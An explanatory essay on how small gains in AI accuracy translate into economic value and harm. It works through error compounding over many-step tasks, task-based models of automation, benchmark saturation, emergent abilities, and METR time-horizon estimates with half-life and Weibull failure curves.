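# How small gains in AI capability turn into economic value and risk

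## What a small gain is and why its effect can be large

AI companies release new models every few months, and a new model usually scores a little higher than its predecessor on tests of skills such as programming or scientific reasoning. A firm that uses the older model has to work out how much more the new one is worth to it, and a regulator has to work out how much more damage someone could do with the new one. Neither can tell from test scores alone. A model that scores one percentage point higher might save a firm a few minutes a week, or it might take over a kind of work that the firm previously needed people to do.

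How much a small gain matters depends partly on the user. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical software engineers who both use AI to write code. One has to check the code at regular intervals, say after every few hours' worth of work, and wants as much of it as possible to be right. No model can be right more than 100% of the time, so as models get close to that, she notices less and less difference between an expensive one and a cheap one. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest piece of work that AI can finish with a tolerable rate of errors. That length has no upper limit, so he keeps benefiting from larger models.

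Harm varies in a similar way. Fogelson and colleagues argue that for some dangerous abilities, most of the harm may become possible once a model reaches a fixed level, such as being able to reliably help a user reproduce a software vulnerability or guide a novice through key steps of work on chemical or biological weapons. A small gain that reaches the level matters a great deal, and further gains matter much less. But the number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed of the attack may have no such level, so each improvement in them can add to the damage.

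### The basic terms

A *capability gain* is an improvement in what a model can do, measured on a named scale. Examples are a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% and a rise in the *time horizon* from one hour to two. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured as the time a skilled human would need.

A *step* is the smallest piece of work that can succeed or fail on its own. A *task* consists of several steps, and people judge it as a whole. If a report takes 20 steps and one of them puts a wrong figure on the first page, the client may send the report back even though the other 19 steps succeeded. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction in its economic model of automation. Its example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data,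 builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If she asks an AI tool for the draft and lets it run the analysis too, those two steps become one task, with one output for her to look at. Older economic models don't group steps into tasks, and they use "task" for what Demirer and colleagues call a step.

Two steps are *complements* when improving one is worth more the better the other is done. Suppose a parcel arrives only if one person packs it properly and another addresses it properly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Raising the share of parcels packed properly from 50% to 60% delivers 5 more parcels per 100 if half are addressed properly, and 9 more if 90% are. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organizations, repeats the general definition given by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, that doing more of one thing raises the returns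 from doing more of the other. With *substitutes*, doing more of one thing lowers the returns from doing more of the other. Two proofreaders who read the same text and miss errors independently are substitutes. If the first improves from catching 50% of the errors to 60%, the pair catches 5 more errors per 100 when the second catches half of them, but only 1 more when the second catches 90%.

Returns are *convex* when each additional unit of ability adds more value than the one before it, and *concave* when it adds less. If a model's score goes from 70 to 80 to 90 and its value to a firm goes from $100 to $120 to $160, returns are convex over that range. If the value goes from $100 to $120 to $130, they are concave. The same product can have convex returns while the model is becoming good enough to use and concave returns afterwards.

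### Jobs as sets of tasks

Economists long studied technology with an aggregate production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to its labor and capital. In this formula, a new technology makes labor or capital more productive. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that such formulas hide how a technology affects different jobs. The task-based view breaks production into tasks, each of which a firm assigns to people or machines.

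*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a handbook chapter on this approach, uses the smartphone as its example. Someone has to design the phone, make its chip, battery, camera and sensors, assemble them, check the quality, manage the stock, and then advertise, transport and sell the finished phones. Assembly alone could go to craft workers, to low-skill workers, to people working with computerized equipment or to robots. The chapter traces the idea to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira and credits a 2003 paper by David Autor and co-authors with the first systematic use of it to study inequality. That paper argued that computers can replace people in routine work because programmers can turn such work into step-by-step instructions.

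In this framework, a new technology can make workers more productive at tasks they already do, as a better drill does, or make machines better at tasks they already do. It can also move tasks from people to machines or create new tasks. A slightly better AI model may well do several of these at once. It does the work firms already give it a little better, and it becomes just good enough for some work that firms had left to people.

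That second effect can be worth little to the firm. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of the field, sets out a formal version of the model in which people and machines are perfect substitutes within a narrow task. Total output is the workers' hours times their productivity, plus the amount of machinery times its productivity, so the firm gives the whole task to whichever costs less per unit of output. Suppose a worker does the task for $100, and the cost of doing it with AI falls from $101 to $99. The firm switches the whole task to AI and saves $1. If the task makes up a tenth of the firm's costs, total costs fall by 0.1%. The worker may lose a job even though the firm saves very little. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise note that automation can have major effects on the distribution of income while doing little for productivity, and Restrepo uses the label "so-so" for technologies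 that replace people and save little money.

The framework fits data on earlier technologies well. Acemoglu and colleagues divided US workers into 500 groups by traits such as education and age, and found that between 1980 and 2016, a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation saw its wages fall by 12% relative to other groups. Automation and new tasks together accounted for 67% to 84% of the changes in wages between groups. This is good evidence that it matters who or what does each task. But the period ends before the current AI models, and the figures measure how many tasks people lost rather than how much the machines improved, so they don't show the economic value of a one-percentage-point gain in accuracy.

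The basic model also assumes that doing one task badly does not reduce the value of the others. It does allow tasks to be complements in quantity, as a car needs both an engine and wheels, and in the strictest version a firm has to complete every task to produce a single unit. Popular measures of a job's "exposure" to AI, which rate the job by the share of its tasks that AI can do, rest on the same assumption. Alex Imas and a co-author, in the essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, call it "almost certainly wrong for most real-world jobs". They point out that a cook cannot follow only most of a recipe, and a programmer cannot hand in code that only partly works. Autor (2015), in *Why are there still so many jobs?*, made a related point about older machines. Most work needs several essential inputs, so when machines get better at one set of tasks, the tasks that remain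 with people generally become more valuable.

### What enlarges the effect and what shrinks it

If a small gain brings a small saving in the basic model, a large effect must come from something the model leaves out. There are four main candidates.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that even marginal gains in single-step accuracy can let a model finish much longer tasks, because errors compound over many steps. Steps can also be complements in quality, which means that doing one step well is worth more when the others are done well. In the production process described in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), a mistake in any one task can sharply cut the value of the product. A gain can carry AI past a threshold at which the cheapest way to divide the work between people and AI changes. Finally, in some markets rewards depend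 on rank, so a tiny lead can win an entire government contract. In 1981, Sherwin Rosen analyzed the "superstar" earnings that such markets produce.

Compounding and complementarity both involve multiplying probabilities or qualities. So when AI does every step of a job, an estimate that adds the two together counts the same effect twice.

Thresholds can also explain why better AI may have little effect for a while. Demirer and colleagues find that a better model may bring little benefit if it leaves the division of work unchanged, which they think is especially likely early on, when AI quality is low. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a related result in *O-Ring Automation*, where firms automate in lumps even when AI quality improves smoothly, and may have to automate several tasks together or none. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of firms that combine people and AI agents,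 uses thresholds to explain how AI can improve rapidly across many domains with relatively little economic change. These results are all theoretical, and a firm cannot work out where its own thresholds lie just from knowing that thresholds exist.

Other forces make the effect smaller. A bottleneck, or a step that does not improve, limits what improvement elsewhere can achieve. Some measures also have a ceiling. An error rate cannot fall below zero, and a customer may stop caring well before that. Competition can prevent a firm from profiting from an improvement even when the total benefit stays the same. If every firm in an industry can buy the same better model, prices tend to fall and customers receive much of the gain. The model's developer has a similar problem. Fogelson and colleagues show that, on any measure with a ceiling, developers on a fixed budget eventually catch up with those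 who spend exponentially more, provided that hardware and algorithms keep improving for everyone.

### A job of 50 steps

Suppose a job, such as a long data analysis, has 50 steps and takes a skilled person 10 hours, or 12 minutes a step. An AI model gets each step wrong 2% of the time, and its successor gets each one wrong 1% of the time. *Reliability per step*, the probability that a model gets one step right, therefore rises from 98% to 99%, which would hardly stand out in a table of test results. These round numbers are invented, and in real work some steps are much longer and harder than others.

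This set-up doesn't determine how much the gain is worth. A wrong step might take a person only 12 minutes to redo, or it might ruin the whole job. Someone may have to read all of the AI's output to find the mistake, which could take ten minutes or most of a day. The AI may be able to attempt only 40 of the 50 steps. The firm's rivals may also have bought the same model at the same time.

An estimate has to start with the scale used to measure the gain, because every later number depends on it. One can then calculate the chance that the model completes the whole task, given its reliability per step and the number of steps. This assumes that one bad step spoils the result, which has to be checked for the job at hand. The next factor is the time a person needs to check the output, which helps determine which steps the firm hands over and whether the gain changes the division of work. The steps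 that AI does not do then limit the total value. Competition comes late in the calculation because it mostly determines who keeps that value, though in a market that rewards rank it can also multiply what a small lead earns. By this point the estimate rests on many assumptions, so it needs to be compared with experiments on people who use AI and with tests of AI working alone. Much of the same arithmetic applies to a dangerous task, but the result is a change in someone's chance of causing harm, which a regulator has to combine with how bad the harm would be and how many people might try.

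## Choosing the scale on which to measure the gain

When a model goes from getting 98% of steps right to getting 99% right, its accuracy rises by one percentage point and its error rate halves. If one wrong step spoils a task and errors are independent, the length of task it has an even chance of finishing about doubles, from 34 steps to 69. All three measures describe the same improvement, so whether it counts as small depends on which measure matters.

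Percentages are not meaningful on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, uses such a scale when it turns their votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford research institute, lists the top US model at 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese model at 1,464, and gives the lead as 2.7%. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes. The 39-point difference is meaningful, because by the usual chess formula it implies that voters with a preference pick the US model about 56% of the time.

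### Measures with and without a ceiling

Fogelson and colleagues classify measures by whether a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially. The effective computing power behind the first developer's models grows by a factor of *a* per year, and that behind the second's by a larger factor *b*. A measure is "meek" if the gap between their scores eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

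In symbols, P(C) is the score of a model trained with effective compute C, and both developers start from C₀. The measure is meek if

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows,

for every b > a > 1 and every C₀. The definition assumes that P is smooth and never falls as compute rises.

Every measure with a ceiling is meek, meaning that the gap between a frugal developer's score and a bigger spender's eventually closes. Percent correct is one such measure. A score that never falls and cannot pass a ceiling must settle at some highest level. Both developers' scores settle at the same level, but the frugal developer's takes longer. The theorem does not establish when the gap will close, and Fogelson and colleagues note that it first widens.

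A measure without a ceiling can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. Under a mild condition on how steadily P grows, the gap closes if and only if P(C)/log log C tends to zero, where C is compute. Each developer's compute grows exponentially, so its logarithm grows linearly, roughly as t log b for the big spender and t log a for the frugal developer. The ratio of these two logarithms approaches a constant, so the difference between their logarithms does too. A score equal to log log C therefore leaves a gap that neither closes nor keeps growing. Squaring a model's training compute raises log log C by only about 0.7, so most measures that keep rising with compute will grow faster than log log C.

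Chess shows how closely related the two kinds of measure can be. Chess ratings are based on a number for each player's strength. In a game without draws, a player ten times as strong as the opponent wins about 91% of the time, one 100 times as strong wins 99%, and one 1,000 times as strong wins 99.9%. Strength can keep rising even when the win rate is close to its limit of 100%. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. Someone who only wants to beat people therefore gains almost nothing from a better chess program, while someone who enters programs in tournaments against each other still benefits.

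The two software engineers differ in the same way, since one cares about the success rate on a fixed amount of work and the other about the length of the work. Fogelson and colleagues plot both measures from a single trend, the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. They let it double every seven months for the leading developer and grow at about 55% of that rate for a frugal one. With their constants, the leading developer's model in early 2025 has a time horizon of 1 hour and succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, while the frugal developer's model has a horizon of 21 minutes and succeeds on 29%. By early 2033 the horizons are about 14,000 hours and 67 hours, but the success rates on one-hour tasks are nearly 100% and 97%. They offer these curves as an illustration, not a forecast.

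### What it takes to halve the errors

The same contrast appears when one works out what a lower error rate costs to produce. Developers train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and the *loss* measures how badly it does so. Leaving out the part of the loss that no model can remove, the loss L is about −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. So p is about e^(−L). If an answer needs T correct tokens in a row, and errors are independent, then

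accuracy = e^(−LT), and error rate ε = 1 − e^(−LT) ≈ LT when LT is small.

The loss falls as a power of training compute C, L = A·C^(−α), where A and α are constants that researchers estimate from data. The error rate is therefore ε ≈ A·T·C^(−α), and halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate this factor at roughly 90, using an α of about 0.15, which fits a well-known 2022 study of how to train models efficiently.

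Engineers often count reliability in "nines", where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is the logarithm of 1/ε, so it rises in proportion to log C and has no upper limit, even though the error rate ε cannot fall below zero. Halving the errors adds 0.3 nines. By the same formula, adding another full nine takes about 3 million times the compute.

Suppose a model starts with an error rate of 4% per step. The table applies the 90-fold estimate three times, and its last column gives the number of steps the model has an even chance of completing without an error.

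| Training compute | Error rate per step | Points of accuracy gained | Nines | Steps completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 4% | – | 1.4 | 17 |
| 90× | 2% | 2 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 8,100× | 1% | 1 | 2.0 | 69 |
| 729,000× | 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.3 | 138 |

Each 90-fold increase in compute adds half as many points of accuracy as the one before, but twice as many steps. Diminishing returns to compute can therefore coexist with growing returns in use. Each extra unit of compute still adds fewer steps than the last, because the number of steps grows only as C^0.15. The gains in steps grow over time only if developers keep multiplying their compute.

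The 90-fold figure probably also leaves out much of recent progress. Using the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues assume, the leading developers' effective compute rises about 11-fold a year, so a 90-fold increase takes about 1.8 years. If lower loss explained all the progress, time horizons would double every 1.8 years, but they double every seven months in the METR trend that Fogelson and colleagues use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) suggests that one reason is reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Progress on METR's time horizon and on two other measures sped up when developers introduced these models, and the trend for them was two to three times as steep. A fourth measure, from a coding test with no outside tools and only five attempts, showed no speed-up. The 90-fold figure is therefore better read as the increase in effective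 compute needed to halve errors through more training of the older kind.

A time horizon that doubles on a fixed schedule appears to accelerate when measured in hours, because each doubling adds more hours than the last. Epoch AI therefore took the logarithm of the horizon before looking for acceleration.

### Scores close to the ceiling

A benchmark, or standard test, may fail to detect a one-point gain. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark *saturated* when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest level the test seems to allow. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise expected from a limited number of questions, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks.

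The standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions is √(s(1−s)/n). On a test of 500 questions, the difference between two models' scores of 98% and 99% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a gap would have to be about 1.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Detecting a one-point gap takes more than 1,100 questions. A firm that compares two models on 500 questions could easily miss that one makes half as many errors as the other. Akhtar and colleagues use a more cautious formula that gives less weight to the size of large tests, and they still found less saturation in larger tests. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference to saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs secret.

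Saturation may mean that models have mastered the material, or it may come from faults in the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed or corrected bad questions in fifteen older benchmarks. Leading models were scoring about 95% on one of these, a set of grade-school math problems called GSM8K, and the paper put the share of faulty questions in it at 5%. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, every model they tested in early 2025 still made mistakes, so the models had more to learn. They reported the number of mistakes each model made instead of its accuracy, because they expected many scores in the high 90s.

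A gain can also look smaller than it was when a test's top score is out of reach. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, and the best score on it rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which cut failures by about a quarter. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. About 82 of them (59%) had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be near 84%, and failures on the sound problems would have fallen by about two-thirds. That estimate isn't reliable either, because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and the company stopped reporting the score.

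### Sudden jumps

Near the bottom of a scale, the choice of measure can make steady progress look abrupt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) answered that many of these abrupt gains came from all-or-nothing scoring.

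Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family of models on addition and multiplication. When they counted wrong digits instead, the same answers showed smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the small models got some answers exactly right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced a jump in some image models, whose reconstruction errors fell smoothly with size, by counting only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

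The choice of scale doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two multiple-choice exams began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model assigned to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that were trained to add numbers, each from a different random starting point, and their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves did not rule out real jumps.

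A more basic reply is that users often face all-or-nothing scoring too. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 helps them little. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and a runner in a hurdle race needs to clear it. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, consist of steps that must all succeed, so the jump in usefulness on these tasks is real, whatever its cause.

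Smooth measures are still useful for forecasting. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer concluded that if AI with general human-level ability emerges, people should be able to see it coming. That holds only if they know which smooth measure to watch and how it translates into success on the task. Windows on Theory notes that people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match scores.

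### Matching the measure to the person affected

A sensible rule is to measure the gain in whatever the user, or the potential victim, would count. Suppose a person can spot each wrong step in the 50-step job immediately and redo it in 12 minutes. The firm should then count errors. The older model makes one error per job on average and the newer one makes half of one, so the upgrade saves six minutes on a job that takes a person 10 hours. If the client accepts only flawless work, the firm should count the share of jobs that are flawless. If the firm wants to hand over longer jobs, it should measure how long a job the model can complete at an acceptable failure rate.

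The right measure can change as models improve. An engineer may check a model's code every few hours only because she doesn't trust the model to work longer on its own. Once the model is almost always right over those few hours, further improvement looks worthless to her until she starts checking once a day instead.

The number of successful attacks usually matters more to victims than the success rate of either attackers or defenders. A filter that goes from stopping 98% of scam messages to 99% improves by only one percentage point but lets through half as many. A one-point gain also doubles a scammer's victims if the messages used to fool 1% of recipients and now fool 2%. If the scammer can also send more messages, a regulator who tracks only the scammer's success rate will underestimate the harm. Each attack may also do more damage as models become more capable. For an attack that someone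 needs to carry out only once, the chance of success is the better measure.

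## Working out success on a long task from reliability per step

If the client accepts only flawless work, the firm with the 50-step job needs to know how often each model gets all 50 steps right. Suppose a mistake on one step makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* then gets two in a row right with probability *p* × *p*, and for *n* steps

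success = pⁿ.

The older model gets 98% of steps right, so it finishes the 50-step job without a mistake 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. The newer one gets 99% right and finishes without a mistake 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. Improving by one percentage point per step therefore lets the model complete about one more job in every four without a mistake.

When the error rate per step, ε = 1 − p, is small, pⁿ is close to e^(−nε), where nε is the average number of mistakes per job. If jobs average one mistake, about 37% have none, and if they average half a mistake, about 61% have none, whether a job has 50 steps or 5,000.

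How much the upgrade helps depends heavily on the length of the task.

| Steps in the task | Success at 98% per step | Success at 99% per step | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 36.4% | 60.5% | 24.1 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 36.6% | 23.3 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 13.4% | 11.6 |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

The gain can't go much above 25 percentage points. The older model, at 98% per step, is about as likely to get one step right as the newer model, at 99%, is to get two in a row right, since 0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.98. So if the newer model succeeds on a task with probability x, the older one succeeds with probability of about x², and the gain is about x − x². This is largest, at 25 points, when x is 50%, which here means a task of 69 steps. The same limit applies whenever a small error rate halves. The 50-step job is close to the length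 at which this upgrade helps most, and a firm whose jobs have 10 steps or 500 would gain much less.

On very long tasks, the relative gain in success rate is more impressive than the absolute gain. At 200 steps, the newer model is almost eight times as likely to succeed, but it still fails 87% of the time. Whether it is useful for tasks of that length depends on how cheaply the firm can spot a failure and try again.

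### The length of task a model can finish

One can also fix the success rate and ask how long a task the model can manage. Setting pⁿ equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives n ln p = ln s, so the longest task has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length. For s = 50% it is 34 steps for the older model and 69 for the newer one. At 12 minutes a step, that is 6.9 hours and 13.8 hours of skilled human work, and the 10-hour job falls between them.

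The upgrade doubles the horizon at any success rate the firm requires, but both horizons shrink quickly as that rate rises. If the firm needs 80% of jobs to be flawless, the older model can handle jobs of up to 11 steps and the newer one up to 22. If it needs 99%, the newer model can handle only one-step jobs, and the older model falls short even on those.

For the 50% horizon to double from 1 step to 2, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, a gain of 21 percentage points. Doubling it further to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps requires accuracies of 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%, so the last doubling takes a gain of one point.

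Sinha and colleagues derive the formula by assuming, for simplicity, that each step has the same independent chance of error and that the model never corrects a mistake. The first assumption failed in an experiment they then ran.

### Adding up numbers for a long time

In the experiment, a language model receives a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The model is given both the list and the words to look up, so it doesn't need to plan or have outside knowledge. So any failure on a long run must come from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

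Sinha and colleagues gave this task to several sizes of two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and told the models to answer without working anything out first. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Bigger models lasted for more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, though with at most four sizes per family, the researchers did not try to fit a law to the trend.

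Two possible reasons for the decline are that models cope badly with long inputs and that their own earlier mistakes lead them to make more. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, so length alone does some harm. The more errors the researchers planted, the worse the models did, including the very large ones. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. A likely cause is that developers train language models to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

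Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write out their working did not have the same effect, and prompting them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Deleting the earlier turns from the record helped.

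Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a flawless job, because it begins only after the first mistake. But it does leave a firm that repairs mistakes with more of them to repair. Suppose the older model gets 2% of steps wrong until its first mistake and 10% wrong from then on. It would still finish 36% of the 50-step jobs without a mistake, but the average number of mistakes per job would rise from 1 to about 2.5. Degradation from long inputs can also cause the first mistake, so it can lower the chance of a flawless job.

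Sinha and colleagues also looked for the longest sum that each model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning first, even very large models failed on sums of more than six numbers. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but they show how much the formula magnifies small differences. If errors were constant and independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step and Claude 4 Sonnet's about 99.95%, so a gap of about 0.04 percentage points would account for the fivefold difference in length.

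Adding numbers is a narrow test, and Sinha and colleagues describe progress on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Real steps vary in difficulty, a job may have several correct plans, and a worker can often undo a mistake. However, self-conditioning also appeared in more realistic tests of AI agents, including one of online shopping.

### Whether the risk stays constant on real tasks

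Measuring how success falls with length on more realistic work requires results from many tasks of different lengths. The best-known collection is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as new models come out. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR produced its estimates up to May 2026. METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that scores the answer. It timed software engineers on the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, it used an expert's estimate. AI models then attempted each task on their own, usually several times, and METR did not count how long they took.

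For each model, METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with the logarithm of human time *t*:

ln(success / failure) = α − β log₂ t.

The 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of *t* at which both sides of the equation equal zero. The procedure does not assume that a task consists of steps.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for an earlier version of the data. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. If T is the 50% horizon, then

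success = 2^(−t/T),

which is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. It is also pⁿ again, with minutes of human time in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why being able to do a day's work doesn't mean being able to do two days' work by doing it twice.

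The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes and the 80% horizon at 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which he considered close enough given the noise. He thought the model's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, though it has one parameter fewer.

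Human results fit a constant risk of failure less well. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant risk would reduce that to about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that averaging over people of different ability would produce this pattern even if each person had a constant risk.

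The same thing can happen with tasks. Suppose a model has a 0.5% risk of error per step on half of a firm's tasks and a 3.5% risk on the other half, for an average of 2%. It would complete 47% of 50-step tasks and 18% of 200-step tasks. If the risk were 2% on every task, it would complete only 36% and 2%. The risk per step seems to fall as a task goes on, but only because most of the hard tasks have already failed.

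### Ord changes his mind

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of constant risk. What persuaded him was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It has one more parameter than Ord's curve, the shape *k*. In terms of the 50% horizon T,

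success = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ).

With *k* = 1, this is the half-life model. With *k* below 1, the risk of failure declines as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* cluster around 0.6 for AI models, and his estimate for humans is about 0.37. An extra parameter always improves the fit, so Ord did not count the better fit as decisive. He gave more weight to *k* being significantly below 1 for every AI model.

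The shape makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. The table compares workers with the same horizon and different values of *k*.

| Length of the task | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI models (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

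On a task ten times as long as their 50% horizon, people would succeed 20% of the time and AI models 6%. For the same 50% horizon, a lower *k* means more success on tasks longer than the horizon but less on shorter ones, so it is worse for anyone who needs high reliability. With *k* = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, compared with about 1/70 if the risk were constant.

When *k* is below 1, halving the error rate also lengthens the 50% horizon by more than it would under constant risk. Ord notes that *k* barely changed as models improved, and that progress came from cutting the risk by the same proportion at every point in a task. Suppose the older model still completes 36% of 50-step jobs, but with *k* = 0.6, and the newer one halves the risk throughout. Success on 50 steps rises to 60%, almost exactly as it did under constant risk. But the 50% horizon goes from 27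 steps to 85, more than tripling, where under constant risk it would only double. Doubling the horizon therefore requires cutting the risk by only about a third.

The Weibull curve may not be the right one. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, and the two differ greatly at very high and very low success rates. For example, where METR's curve gives a 99% horizon of 20 minutes, the Weibull curve gives one minute. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but his main conclusion is that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. A firm that needs 99% reliability can't work out the 99% horizon from a published 50% horizon.

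Repeated attempts at the same task also suggest that failures aren't just random slips. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model tried a task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the task's length, the figure would be about 60%. A 50% success rate therefore comes partly from some tasks that the model nearly always completes and others that it nearly always fails. This fits the explanation that the declining risk comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

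They also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length on tasks longer than those METR has used.

### How fast time horizons are growing

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The larger set was soon too easy as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She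 explained that the set had few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses.

METR added harder tasks in its November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

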